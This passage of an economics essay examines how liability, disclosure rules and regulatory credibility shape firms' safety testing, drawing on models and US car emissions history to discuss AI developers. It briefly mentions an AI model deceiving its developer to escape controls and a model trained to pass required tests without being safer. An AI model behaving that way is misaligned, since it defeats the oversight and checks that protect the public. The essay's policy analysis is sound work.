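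Suppose a test costs 2, and that good and bad results are equally likely. A good result would raise the firm's profit by 10 if it became public, and a bad one would lower it by 10. If the firm has to publish either result, it expects to gain nothing and loses the cost of the test, so it doesn't test. If it can hide a bad result, it expects a gain of 5 and a net profit of 3, so it does. (The example ignores customers who grow suspicious when a firm says nothing.)

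Firms test more under voluntary disclosure, so customers hear good news more often. In a later version of the paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) explain that voluntary disclosure is better overall if this benefit outweighs the harm from hidden bad news and the cost of the extra tests. The same trade-off exists under negligence. Under strict liability, firms don't care whether they reveal the risk, so voluntary and mandatory disclosure have the same effect.

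The argument is about customers, and it leaves out much of the value of AI safety tests. A developer that finds a dangerous capability can add safeguards, even if it never tells anyone. If it does nothing, the people most at risk may be strangers who have no say in whether the model is used.

### A model of how hard firms look

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides limited resources between building a product and investigating its harm. The more the firm puts into investigation, the more likely it is to learn how harmful the product is, but the less likely it is to get the product to work. As an example, they mention that OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a team on long-term risks but never delivered it.

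In the model, the regulator can act only after the product is on the market. If someone has established the harm, the regulator can ban the product or allow it and impose a fine, which can also represent the cost of compulsory safeguards. If nobody knows the harm, the regulator can investigate or try to ban the product as a precaution, but it can't impose a fine without proof of harm.

The following simplified case shows how this affects testing. The regulator doesn't investigate, and the product's chance of success equals the share of resources that the firm spends on building it. A successful product earns 10, and the fine for known harm is 4. If the firm spends a share p on investigation, and a product of unknown harm has a chance f of being banned, the firm maximises

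$$(1-p)\,[\,6p + 10(1-p)(1-f)\,]$$

The factor in front is the chance that the product works. The terms in brackets cover two cases. With probability p, the investigation establishes the harm and the firm keeps 6 after the fine. Otherwise, the harm stays unknown and the firm keeps the full 10 unless the regulator bans the product.

| Chance that an uninvestigated product is banned | Share spent on investigation | Chance the product works | Firm's expected profit |
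|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.0 |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 5.0 |
| 70% | 0% | 100% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 |
| 90% | 40% | 60% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |

The fine is 4 in every row, but the share of its resources that the firm spends on investigation ranges from zero to half. If the regulator tolerates ignorance, finding the harm can only cost the firm money. If the regulator is likely to ban an uninvestigated product, the firm will accept a fine to keep selling.

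A larger fine for known harm can also lead the firm to investigate less and so learn less about harm. When the chance of a ban is 90 per cent, the firm spends about 44 per cent on investigation if there is no fine, 33 per cent if the fine is 6, and nothing once the fine reaches 8.

But this alone doesn't show that a rule reduces testing. Without a rule, the firm in the example would earn 10 whether or not it knew the harm, so it would investigate nothing. A rule can reduce testing only if the firm already has its own reason to test. Suppose, going beyond the paper, that a product whose harm is known earns 25 because customers can use it with confidence. Without a rule, the firm spends about 17 per cent of its resources on investigation. A fine of 4 for known harm, with no risk of a ban, lowers this to about 5 per cent. If the government adds a 90 per cent chance of a ban for uninvestigated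 products, the share rises to about 48 per cent.

### Why good regulation can leave firms with no reason to test

Figueroa and colleagues also prove that the firm investigates nothing when the regulator's decisions about bans, fines and investigations are the best ones for society. When the expected harm is smaller than the product's total value, this regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so revealing the harm gains the firm nothing and risks a fine. When the expected harm is larger, the regulator bans such a product, and the firm would like to escape the ban. But the regulator investigates as much as it should only if fines take the firm's whole profit, so the firm earns nothing by proving that the product is acceptable.

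The second result depends on the assumption that the regulator cares about consumers and the fines they receive, but not about the firm's profit. Such a regulator investigates enough only when a fine transfers all of that profit to consumers. A regulator that also valued the firm's profit would investigate enough even with lower fines.

Governments can still get firms to investigate by making the regulator's decisions worse in other respects, for instance by limiting fines and letting it ban products too readily. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the expected harm. In the paper's numerical examples, the product is worth 2 to society before harm, split equally between consumers and the firm. If the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40 per cent of its resources on investigation, but getting it to do so would distort the regulator's decisions too much, so under the best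 available rule it spends nothing. If the expected harm is 1.65, the distortion is worth accepting, and the firm spends 38 per cent. If the expected harm is below 1, the value to consumers, no combination of fines, bans and budgets makes the firm investigate.

Competition makes each firm investigate less, because resources it spends on finding harm could have helped it beat its rival. The firms' combined investigation, however, can be more or less than a single firm would do alone. In one example, a firm with no competitor spends 47.5 per cent of its resources on investigation. If two firms compete and luck plays little part in who wins, both spend nothing. If luck plays a large part, each spends about 31 per cent, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm is 52 per cent. So the effect of a race between AI developers on investigation depends partly on whether a developer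 would lose its lead by diverting a little computing power.

The model fits AI imperfectly. It focuses on products that are hard to change once their harm is discovered, such as asbestos and lead paint, though Figueroa and colleagues also include social media platforms. A developer can retrain an AI system or add filters, so testing is more valuable than the model implies. The model also assumes that the results of an investigation automatically become public. Figueroa and colleagues note that if firms could hide results, regulators would become more suspicious, which might lead firms to investigate more or less.

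### How current laws treat ignorance and knowledge

The main laws on frontier AI differ in how much they let the developer decide. The EU row in the table below covers the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones.

| Law | Testing | Reporting serious incidents | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developer publishes its own framework and must follow it | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Yes, for staff who work on catastrophic risks |
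| RAISE Act (New York) | Developer publishes its own framework and must follow it | Within 72 hours | Through the state's general labour law |
| EU AI Act | Law requires evaluations, including adversarial testing | Without undue delay | Through the EU's whistleblower directive |

The most direct way to deal with a firm that would rather not know about dangers is to require it to test for them. The EU comes closest to doing this. Under SB 53, a developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks and publish a summary of the results when it releases a new frontier model. It can't ignore the risks completely, but it largely decides how hard to look. In Polinsky and Shavell's terms, SB 53 combines mandatory disclosure with a fairly weak duty to learn, which could tempt a developer to promise only tests that it expects to pass.

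Even a strict duty to test can't guarantee a good test. A developer could ask a model a few simple questions about pathogens and record that it found no danger, although a skilled tester could have found one with several weeks of work. Outside evaluators reduce this problem if they can choose their own tests.

The EU's AI Office can also evaluate models itself. In the simplified case above, this would give the firm less reason to test, because it could leave the work to the regulator. If the regulator had an even chance of establishing the harm of an uninvestigated product, and would still ban the product 90 per cent of the time when it could not, the firm's spending on investigation would fall from 40 per cent to nothing. Less private testing would not necessarily be a loss if the regulator could test just as well, but AI developers know their systems much better than the regulator does.

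A company that must report what it discovers has some reason to monitor its systems less closely. SB 53 addresses one version of this problem. It requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but exempts deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. A developer can therefore test for deception without having to file an incident report each time it finds some. However, the exception is narrow and doesn't cover lawsuits.

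Protecting whistleblowers makes it harder for a company to hide a bad test result. By itself, this could discourage testing, just as compulsory disclosure can. But employees can also report that the company never ran the tests it promised. SB 53 covers both situations because it protects staff who report either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Protecting the second kind of report makes it riskier for a company not to test, so the overall effect on testing could be positive. That probably depends on whether the company's promises are specific enough for an employee to say that it broke them.

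None of the three laws stops a court from using a developer's safety tests against the developer. SB 53 exempts incident reports and certain risk assessments sent to the state from California's public records law, so journalists and rivals can't get them through a records request. But a victim who sues could still ask a court to order the developer to hand over its own documents.

Europe's revised Product Liability Directive will let courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that its product was defective if it refuses. A company can usually defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Its own ignorance is not a defense, so it gains much less by not testing. The directive helps less when the victim can't show what caused the harm, although courts may ease that burden in technically complex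 cases.

Other fields do protect test results, with conditions. Since 1996, American lenders have been able to test themselves for illegal discrimination and keep the results out of most legal proceedings if they correct any likely violations they find. The protection doesn't cover information the law already requires them to collect. In aviation, a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection excludes crimes and accidents.

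A similar protection for AI would be most useful for voluntary tests that a developer would otherwise avoid. Victims would lose little, because the evidence would not have existed without the protection. If the developer would have run the tests anyway, the protection would take evidence away from victims without leading to more testing. Requiring the developer to fix what it finds, as the lending law does, would at least improve safety somewhat.

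Protection from fines may also fail to produce any testing if firms lose nothing by not investigating. In the simplified case, removing the fine of 4 lets the firm keep 10 when the harm is known. But if the regulator never bans uninvestigated products, the firm also keeps 10 when it knows nothing, so it still has no reason to investigate. If there were instead a 90 per cent chance that the regulator would ban an uninvestigated product, and the fine were 8, halving the fine would raise spending on investigation from nothing to 40 per cent.

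## How firms can withhold investment to make a regulator retreat

A firm can also hold back safety work to change the rule itself. This can succeed when a rule is affordable only if firms have prepared for it, because a government may drop a rule that nobody is ready to meet. Gersbach and Glazer (1999) studied this possibility for pollution rules in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*. They compare it to what economists call a hold-up problem, in which one side of a deal invests too little because of how it expects the two sides to bargain afterwards.

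### A rule that works only if firms prepare for it

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a rule would benefit society by 10. Complying would cost a firm 14 without earlier research. If the firm first invests 3 in better technology, compliance costs only 4, for a total of 7. The government announces the rule in advance but reviews it before it takes effect, and keeps it only if compliance will then cost less than 10.

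If the firm invests, the government keeps the rule and the firm pays 7. If the firm withholds the investment, the rule would impose a cost of 14 for a benefit of 10, so the government drops it and the firm pays nothing. Society loses the net gain of 3 that the rule would have brought if the firm had invested.

| | Firm invests | Firm withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Government would retreat | Pays 7 | Pays 0 |
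| Rule is fixed | Pays 7 | Pays 14 |

Under a fixed rule the firm invests, because being unprepared would cost it 14, twice as much as investing. Its threat to do no research is credible only while it expects the government to retreat. The government can still get the firm to invest without being certain to enforce the rule. If the chance that it would enforce the rule on an unprepared firm is q, withholding investment costs the firm 14q on average, so the firm invests whenever q is above 50 per cent.

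Firms also put off investment for innocent reasons. *Waiting on the Courts* (2017) notes that, in economic theory, uncertainty should make firms delay investments they can't reverse. Its example is the Clean Power Plan, a US rule on carbon emissions from power stations that the Supreme Court put on hold. Suppose a firm can't affect a court's ruling on whether a rule survives. Investing costs 3 now and another 4 if the rule survives, while waiting costs 14 if it survives. The firm should then invest if the chance of survival is above 30 per cent. At 40 per cent, that firm prepares for the rule, while a firm whose lack of preparation might kill the rule strategically withholds investment.

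### Why a government might stand firm

American carmakers complained loudly about the pollution standards of the 1970s, won some delays and then installed the equipment, even though by this logic they should never have invested in it. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, explains this by dividing the government into parts. The agency that enforces a rule answers to the legislative committee that wrote it, and the committee usually wants enforcement even when the cost is excessive. The president weighs the interests of the whole country and might prefer to grant relief, but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the agency. The firm therefore doesn't know whether the agency will enforce the rule or the president will step in.

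In Kleit's model, a firm can improve its product early, at a cost of a times the square of the improvement, or at the last minute, at a cost of b times the square. If p is the chance of relief, his equations imply that the firm will make this share of the early improvement that would be best for society:

$$k = \frac{(1-p)(a+b)}{a+(1-p)b}$$

Suppose last-minute changes cost three times as much as early ones (b = 3a). The firm then makes 80 per cent of the ideal early improvement if it sees a 50 per cent chance of relief, and half of it if it sees an 80 per cent chance. It stops making early improvements only if relief is certain. A little doubt that the government will give way can therefore lead firms to do much of the early work, at least when they can prepare in part.

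A president who can grant relief has a reason to hide that power. Once he grants relief, firms know he can, and they will not prepare for the next standard. In the model, he may therefore refuse the first request if the firm has already done much of the work. A firm that has done very little still gets relief, because enforcing the rule would cost too much.

In 1975 Congress set fuel economy standards that would apply from 1978. In 1984 and 1985 carmakers asked the government to relax the standards for the following model years. It agreed, but only as each model year was starting. If it had refused, the firms would have had no time left for development and would have had to sell fewer large cars. The late decision gave them a reason to keep working on fuel economy, whether or not officials intended it to.

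### When a rival prepares anyway

Withholding investment is riskier for a firm that has competitors. Suppose there are two identical firms, and society gains 10 from each one's compliance. If neither invests, compliance would cost 28 in total, more than the gain of 20, and the government drops the rule. If only one invests, compliance costs that firm 4 and the other 14, a total of 18, so the government keeps the rule. The unprepared firm must then raise its prices, and some of its customers switch to its rival. If those customers are worth more than the 7 the rival has paid for investment and compliance, the rival is better off than it would be without the rule.

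The table shows one firm's gain or loss when the customers who switch are worth 9 to either firm.

| | Rival invests | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | −7 | +2 |
| Firm withholds | −23 | 0 |

Each firm does better here by investing, whatever its rival does, so both invest and pay 7, although both would have been better off if neither had. If the customers are worth only 5, a firm that invests alone loses 2, so each prefers to withhold as long as the other does. The industry can then escape the rule, but only if the firms trust each other, because if one starts preparing, the other has to follow.

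Economists call the investor's strategy "raising rivals' costs." In *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Puller (2006) weighs it against the ratchet effect, which discourages innovation because a firm that finds a cheaper way to comply gives the regulator a reason to demand more. In his model, the regulator announces a standard, firms do their research, and the regulator then revises the standard unless it can commit to the one it announced. His numerical example compares a monopoly with a market of two firms.

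| Market | Regulator can commit | Share of pollution per unit removed | Innovation | Share of possible benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Yes | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm | No | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms | Yes | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms | No | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

If a regulator has not committed to a rule, a monopolist does no research, while two competitors do almost as much as they would under a fixed rule. Competition can therefore substitute for commitment, but only if each firm can keep its discoveries to itself. When 40 per cent of each firm's new technology leaks to the other, innovation falls by half, and when 80 per cent leaks, it stops.

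Puller also finds that a firm with moderately lower compliance costs than its rival may innovate more when the regulator can't commit, because it hopes to push the standard high enough to drive the rival out. He warns that these results depend on the formulas he chose.

In the early 1990s, the oil company Unocal gave California's Air Resources Board research showing that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, and the board adopted a standard that overlapped with Unocal's pending patent. Unocal didn't announce the patent until 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect. Courts later ruled that it could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

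As Puller summarises it, Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, shows that firms that choose their investment jointly will invest too little if the regulator doesn't know what they are capable of. A regulator that sees no progress can't tell whether the firms tried and failed or never tried. If the firms invested separately, one firm's success would show the regulator what was possible. An agreement among firms to share or coordinate their research therefore deserves suspicion, because it could deprive the regulator of that evidence.

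### Permits and subsidies

Gersbach and Glazer find that tradeable permits can solve the hold-up problem, though a tax on emissions may not. The example suggests why. Suppose each of the two firms must either clean up one unit of pollution or hold a permit for it. A firm that invests 3 can then clean up two units for 4 each, at a total cost of 11. A rival that has not invested would pay up to 14 for the spare permit, so the investor could make a profit of up to 3 even if it won no customers. Both firms know this, so neither can count on the other to withhold investment.

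If both firms invest, neither needs to buy a permit, and the price is low. Gersbach and Glazer point out that a permit market with no trade may therefore be a sign that firms have cut pollution a great deal.

Subsidies are another remedy. Breitscheidel and Gersbach find that subsidies can always solve the hold-up problem when each unit of pollution does the same damage, and they suggest funding them with a tax on dirtier cars. A government could subsidise AI safety research in much the same way. Permits would be harder to adapt to AI because there is no agreed unit of danger for firms to trade.

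### Pretending to comply

A firm can also neglect its research and hide the fact. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting about 480,000 diesel cars with software that let them pass official tests but switched off pollution controls in normal driving. Guo, Parlane and Ryan (2025) modelled this choice in *Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry*.

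In the earlier example of a single firm facing a fixed rule, the firm might also cheat. If the regulator catches it, it must pay a fine of 40 and then comply properly, which costs a firm that has done no research 54 in total. With a one in ten chance of being caught, cheating costs 5.4 on average. That is less than the 7 the firm would pay to invest and comply honestly, so it cheats. If the chance of detection doubles to one in five, cheating costs 10.8 on average, and the firm does the research. Even a rule that the government will never drop therefore has little effect if the government can't tell who is obeying it.

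Guo and colleagues find that firms invest less in innovation when they expect to cheat. More surprisingly, tougher enforcement can also reduce investment. When firms cheat only some of the time, tougher enforcement makes cheating rarer, so a firm loses less if its research fails and has less reason to invest. Feigned compliance would be hard to spot if an AI developer trained its model to do well on the required tests without making it safer in use.

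### Car exhausts in the United States

Economists developed much of this theory with the American car industry in mind. In 1957 an industry group reported that catalytic converters, which turn harmful exhaust gases into harmless ones, were the most promising way to reduce hydrocarbons, though it warned of many engineering problems. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation, describes a law that California passed in 1963. The law would make exhaust controls compulsory on new cars within a year of the state certifying that practical systems were available at a reasonable cost.

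In March 1964 the carmakers said they couldn't fit such controls before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from outside suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models. Chrysler's system was cheaper than the suppliers' devices, and the other makers' systems cost about the same. Probably the only thing that had changed in those five months was that someone else had shown it could be done.

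According to The Pop History Dig, the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired from 1953 to 1969 to delay pollution controls. If the allegation is true, they acted as the unified industry that Yao describes. The case was settled, so the allegation was never tested at trial.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 went much further than California had. It required cuts of 90 per cent in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1975 and in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Congress deliberately chose levels that existing technology couldn't reach. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, said that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles", according to *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a page on the Cry Wolf Project's advocacy website.

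The carmakers won several delays. Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004) trace them in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, a report for California's Air Resources Board.

| Pollutant | Original limit, grams per mile | Original model year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | In force from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | In force from 1981, with waivers for about a third of petrol cars in 1981 and 1982 |
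| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Loosened to 1.0 from 1981, then 0.4 from 1994 |

### Stalling and real difficulty

The Act let the EPA postpone the 1975 standards by one year for firms that had made "all good faith efforts" to meet them. Five carmakers applied in 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's head, refused. After an appeals court told him to reconsider, he granted the delay in April 1973. According to the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), he feared that if the makers fitted catalytic converters to every car at once, shortages of parts or faulty assembly could cause serious economic disruption. So he set tougher interim limits for California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, to make every company gain experience with converters there first.

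Ruckelshaus expected most cars elsewhere to meet the looser national limits without converters. Yet according to Dexter, most new cars sold in the country in the 1975 model year had converters. The industry thus managed nearly the same change that it had said would cause repeated stoppages. This doesn't prove that it could have met the original limits on time, because the interim limits were several times looser.

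The technical problems were real. The law required the equipment to last 50,000 miles. Engelhard, a catalyst maker, said it had tested a converter that met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles and saw no reason it couldn't last the full 50,000. Ford, its partner on the device, replied that the test had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would be unable to buy in 1975. This was a serious objection, because lead ruins catalysts. John German, a former EPA official, told Hagerty that catalytic converters were "black magic" to most people at the time.

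The evidence of stalling is strongest for Chrysler. Chen and colleagues report that it spent 10 to 16 per cent as much as General Motors and Ford on emissions research, which made critics suspect that it was holding out for a delay. Chrysler was smaller and had less money to invest, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. It may also have expected to copy whatever its rivals or suppliers developed.

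Foreign competitors had the most to gain from breaking with the rest of the industry. In early 1975 a General Motors vice president called the three-way converter, which controls nitrogen oxides as well as carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, "a theoretical possibility". In late 1976 Volvo began selling cars in California that used one and met the toughest limits in the 1970 Act. Dexter explains that rising labour costs and a strong currency were hurting Volvo and Saab in America, so they used new technology to defend their sales. General Motors and Ford introduced similar systems in limited numbers in 1977. Volvo had itself applied for a delay in 1972, so a company that once said a standard was impossible to meet may later show that it can be met.

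Congress loosened the nitrogen oxide limit in 1977 despite Volvo's success. In the simple example, one prepared firm is enough to keep the rule in place. But the early three-way systems worked only on four-cylinder engines, and American carmakers still had to adapt them to six- and eight-cylinder engines. A regulator can learn only a limited amount from one firm's success if that firm's products differ from those of other firms.

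Over the longer run, the standards led to much research. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, examined patents on emission controls from 1970 to 1998 and concluded that the standards stimulated innovation and that American firms became more innovative relative to foreign rivals. Patents can't show how much more research the firms would have done if they had known from the start that the deadlines were fixed.

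A comparison with car safety gives some evidence on that. Around 1970 the same companies faced a rule requiring airbags or similar protection by 1973 and 1974, and progress there was much slower. David Gerard and Lester Lave argued in 2002 that the EPA was more credible because it needed an act of Congress to grant long delays, while the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines. The hold-up theory would predict slower progress under the less credible regulator. But Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, object that the argument treats the two technologies as equally ready, when one may have been harder to develop.

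The economic damage was much smaller than the carmakers had warned. Chen and colleagues put the cost of emission controls on a 1981 car at roughly $875 to $1,350 in 2002 dollars. They found no matching rise in car prices and concluded that the rules had only a minor effect on total sales. The exact effect is impossible to isolate because oil shocks and recessions hit in the same years, but American car production continued under the rules.

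### California's zero-emission cars

In 1990 California tried again with a rule that cars with no exhaust emissions must make up 2 per cent of large carmakers' sales in 1998, rising to 10 per cent in 2003. The state rolled back the schedule several times. Puller attributes this to the small number of commercially feasible models, and adds that supporters of electric cars accused the industry of suppressing fuel cell technology to discourage regulation.

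Both explanations fit what happened, which is the difficulty Yao's theory describes. Batteries in the 1990s were heavy and expensive, so honest carmakers could have failed too. But each carmaker knew that a popular electric car would make it harder for the state to relax the rule. The state let companies trade credits for zero-emission cars. Tesla, a new company with no petrol cars to protect, later earned money by selling its credits to older carmakers. Tesla's success shows the value of having a firm that gains from the rule, though it succeeded many years after the original deadline and with much better batteries.

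### How far this applies to AI

Safety research could lower an AI developer's compliance costs in much the same way. If a law required developers to show that a model can't help an amateur build a biological weapon, a company with good tests and safeguards could comply cheaply, while one without them might have to keep its model off the market. If all developers neglected this research, they could make the rule look impossible to meet. This argument relies on analogy, since there seems to be no documented case of an AI developer doing this.

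Current American laws give developers few opportunities for a hold-up. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require plans and reports, which a company can write without years of research. A government has no reason to retreat from a rule that even an unprepared developer can afford to meet. The risk would be greater under a law that required a high level of safety and gave developers several years to reach it.

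Withholding investment also hurts AI developers more than it hurt carmakers. Drivers gained little from their own car's cleaner exhaust, so a carmaker that neglected pollution research lost few customers. A developer that neglects safety may suffer accidents, lose business and lose researchers to a rival. Suppose the investment of 3 also saves the developer 5 by preventing these losses.

| Situation | Net result if it invests | Net result if it withholds | Choice |
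|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | +2 | 0 | Invest |
| Fixed rule | −2 | −14 | Invest |
| Rule that it can defeat by withholding | −2 | 0 | Withhold |

The developer would invest 3 with no rule or with a permanent one, but it invests nothing while it can still hope to defeat the rule. It is therefore withholding the full 3 strategically, and would invest it again if the government either dropped the rule or convinced the developer that the rule would stay.

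If the private benefit were above 7, the developer would invest in all three situations. The private benefit of reducing hallucinations may well be that large, but the benefit of research on rare catastrophes probably is not.

Cutting research is also a clumsy way for an AI developer to influence a regulator, because the developer could instead do the research, use the results in its own products, and tell officials that the science isn't ready. It would then keep the private benefit without strengthening the case for the rule, and its safety budget would not fall. The main obstacle is that the results might not stay secret, because safety researchers often publish their work and move between companies.

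Competition gives some protection against this tactic, because a developer that is ahead on safety has a reason to support a rule that its rivals would find expensive. Developers have split over several bills. But if rivals can easily copy published safety methods, the leader gains little from inventing them, as happens in Puller's model when innovations leak to rivals.

Outside researchers are also in a weaker position than the catalyst makers of 1964, who could buy a car and fit their device to it. They can study an openly released model but need the developer's permission to study the internals of a closed one. A legislature that doubts developers' claims about feasibility could require them to give outside researchers access.

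The pace of AI development partly helps the regulator. Carmakers in the 1970s needed five to seven years to plan a new model, whereas AI developers release new models every few months, so a regulator can soon check whether something has become possible. The same speed makes a real cut risky for the developer, because if it breaks up a safety team to make a point, the researchers may be working for a competitor before the legislature has voted. Small or slow cuts are therefore more plausible than the sudden end of a research programme.

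Whether withholding investment could work in the United States depends partly on Congress, which could override a state's AI rule even if the state was determined to keep it. A developer that expects Congress to do so has less reason to prepare for the rule, even if its own conduct can't influence the vote.

A government could also give extra time only to developers that can show serious research, as the good-faith condition in the Clean Air Act does. In the first example, a firm that withheld investment would then face the full cost of 14, while a firm that tried and failed could still get relief. The condition works only if officials can judge a company's efforts and are willing to refuse extra time to a large company. In 1973 the interim standards applied to Chrysler as well as to the companies that had spent far more.

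## Testing the claim before a rule is passed

A legislature has to judge a developer's forecast while the bill is still a draft, when it can't yet observe the rule's effect on safety spending. It can check how similar forecasts turned out in other industries and whether the developer acts as though it believes its own forecast.

### How forecasts of compliance cost have turned out

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' cost predictions for 28 rules, mostly environmental and workplace safety rules, with the actual costs. Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

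The results differ for unit cost, such as the cost of removing one ton of pollution. For rules from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), these forecasts were often accurate, and when they were wrong, they were too low about as often as too high. But regulators consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that relied on economic incentives, such as tradeable permits.

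An earlier version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), gives a fuller breakdown for 25 rules. It counts a forecast as about right if the true figure fell within the forecast's margin of error or within 25 per cent of the forecast.

| What regulators forecast | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution or other harm removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
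| Cost per unit removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Regulators can overestimate a rule's total cost while underestimating its unit cost, because rules often achieve less than expected. Suppose an agency predicts that factories will remove 1,000 tons of pollution at $10 a ton, for a total of $10,000. If some factories ignore the rule, they may together remove only 600 tons at $12 a ton, for a total of $7,200. Similarly, firms spent far less than forecast on OSHA's 1976 coke oven rule, mainly because many did not fully comply. If an AI safety rule turns out to be cheap, that might likewise mean only that developers did little.

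Some forecasts were too low. Regulators underestimated the total cost of only two rules in the table, both small. One was an EPA ban on the pesticide aldicarb, and the other was an OSHA rule on powered platforms. The EPA's vehicle inspection programme was a larger disappointment. Repairs cost slightly more than predicted and reduced emissions much less, so each unit of pollution removed cost far more than expected. Harrington and colleagues also mention a rule requiring an extra brake light on cars, which cost about twice the forecast, but they left it out because it dealt with road safety.

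Later reviews point the same way, though less strongly. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) made 34 comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) warns that the early reviews relied on small and overlapping samples. For example, the White House budget office reviewed 18 EPA rules in 2005, but took its information on 13 of them from one unpublished study, and only 5 of the 18 were economically significant. The EPA studied five more rules in 2014. Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found that for nearly 70 per cent of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways than the agency had expected.

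Averages can also exaggerate the bias. If one forecast is twice the actual cost and another is half of it, the average ratio of forecast to actual cost is 1.25, even though the two errors are proportionally equal.

### Industry's own forecasts

All these counts concern regulators' forecasts. Harrington and colleagues left out industry's forecasts because firms might overstate costs on purpose. They describe a 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett that looked at both. The EPA's forecasts of capital spending on pollution control ranged from 26 per cent below the reported figure to 156 per cent above it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. The comparison is rough because the study used totals for whole sectors.

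The best-known industry overestimate is of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations. Early industry estimates for the 1990 limits ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by early 1999 permits to emit a ton sold for about $150. Part of the gap came from unforeseen events. Railway deregulation and other outside changes cut emissions by about two million tons, and power stations found they could burn much more low-sulphur coal in old boilers than engineers had thought.

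Regulators' forecasts aren't fully independent of industry's either, because agencies get most of their data from the firms they regulate. When the EPA wrote its water pollution limits between 1972 and 1978, the affected industries sent in most of the comments. From one draft to the next, the agency loosened the limits and raised its estimates of their cost.

An honest forecast can still be far too high. When US officials considered a strict limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, one estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit took effect, farmers found other ways to deal with the problem and destroyed three. A forecast that was right when a firm made it can also be wrong by the time the rule takes effect. In 1986 nobody could commercially produce the chemical that, a few years later, had replaced the ozone-damaging CFC-12 in most new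 American car air conditioners. Harrington and colleagues point out that a rule delayed by industry protests may turn out cheap partly because the delay gave firms time to find better methods.

This record is a reason to discount a developer's estimate of compliance cost, but not to dismiss it. It is also weak evidence on whether a rule would reduce safety investment, because cost forecasts normally leave out the attention managers divert to compliance and the innovation a rule discourages, which are two of the ways a rule could crowd out safety work. Nobody seems to have counted, in any industry, how often a predicted fall in safety spending came true.

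### Why a costless statement says little

Suppose, using made-up figures, that 30 per cent of the firms affected by a rule really would have to cut their safety investment, and that 90 per cent of these firms say so. Suppose 70 per cent of the other firms say it too, because they face no penalty for saying it and it might stop the rule. Out of 1,000 firms, 760 then make the claim, and it is true of 270 of them. A legislator who hears a firm make the claim should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it is true from 30 per cent to only about 36 per cent.

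Now suppose that a firm can do something that would be much more costly if its claim were false. If 80 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second would do it, 240 firms with a genuine reduction act, along with 70 others. Seeing a firm take this step raises the chance to about 77 per cent, and seeing it refuse lowers the chance to about 9 per cent. The general rule is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{share of the first group that does it}}{\text{share of the second group that does it}}$$

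The fraction is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, for the statement and 0.8/0.1, or 8, for the act. A legislator can multiply the fractions from several tests only if the tests are independent, so two letters drafted by the same lobbyist should count roughly as one.

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a statement can convey when the speaker faces no penalty for lying and wants something different from the listener. Suppose a rule would reduce a firm's safety investment by some amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and only the firm knows which. The government wants to grant relief equal to the true amount, and the firm wants 10 more than that. If the government believed exact figures, the firm would add 10 to its own, so the government can't rely on them.

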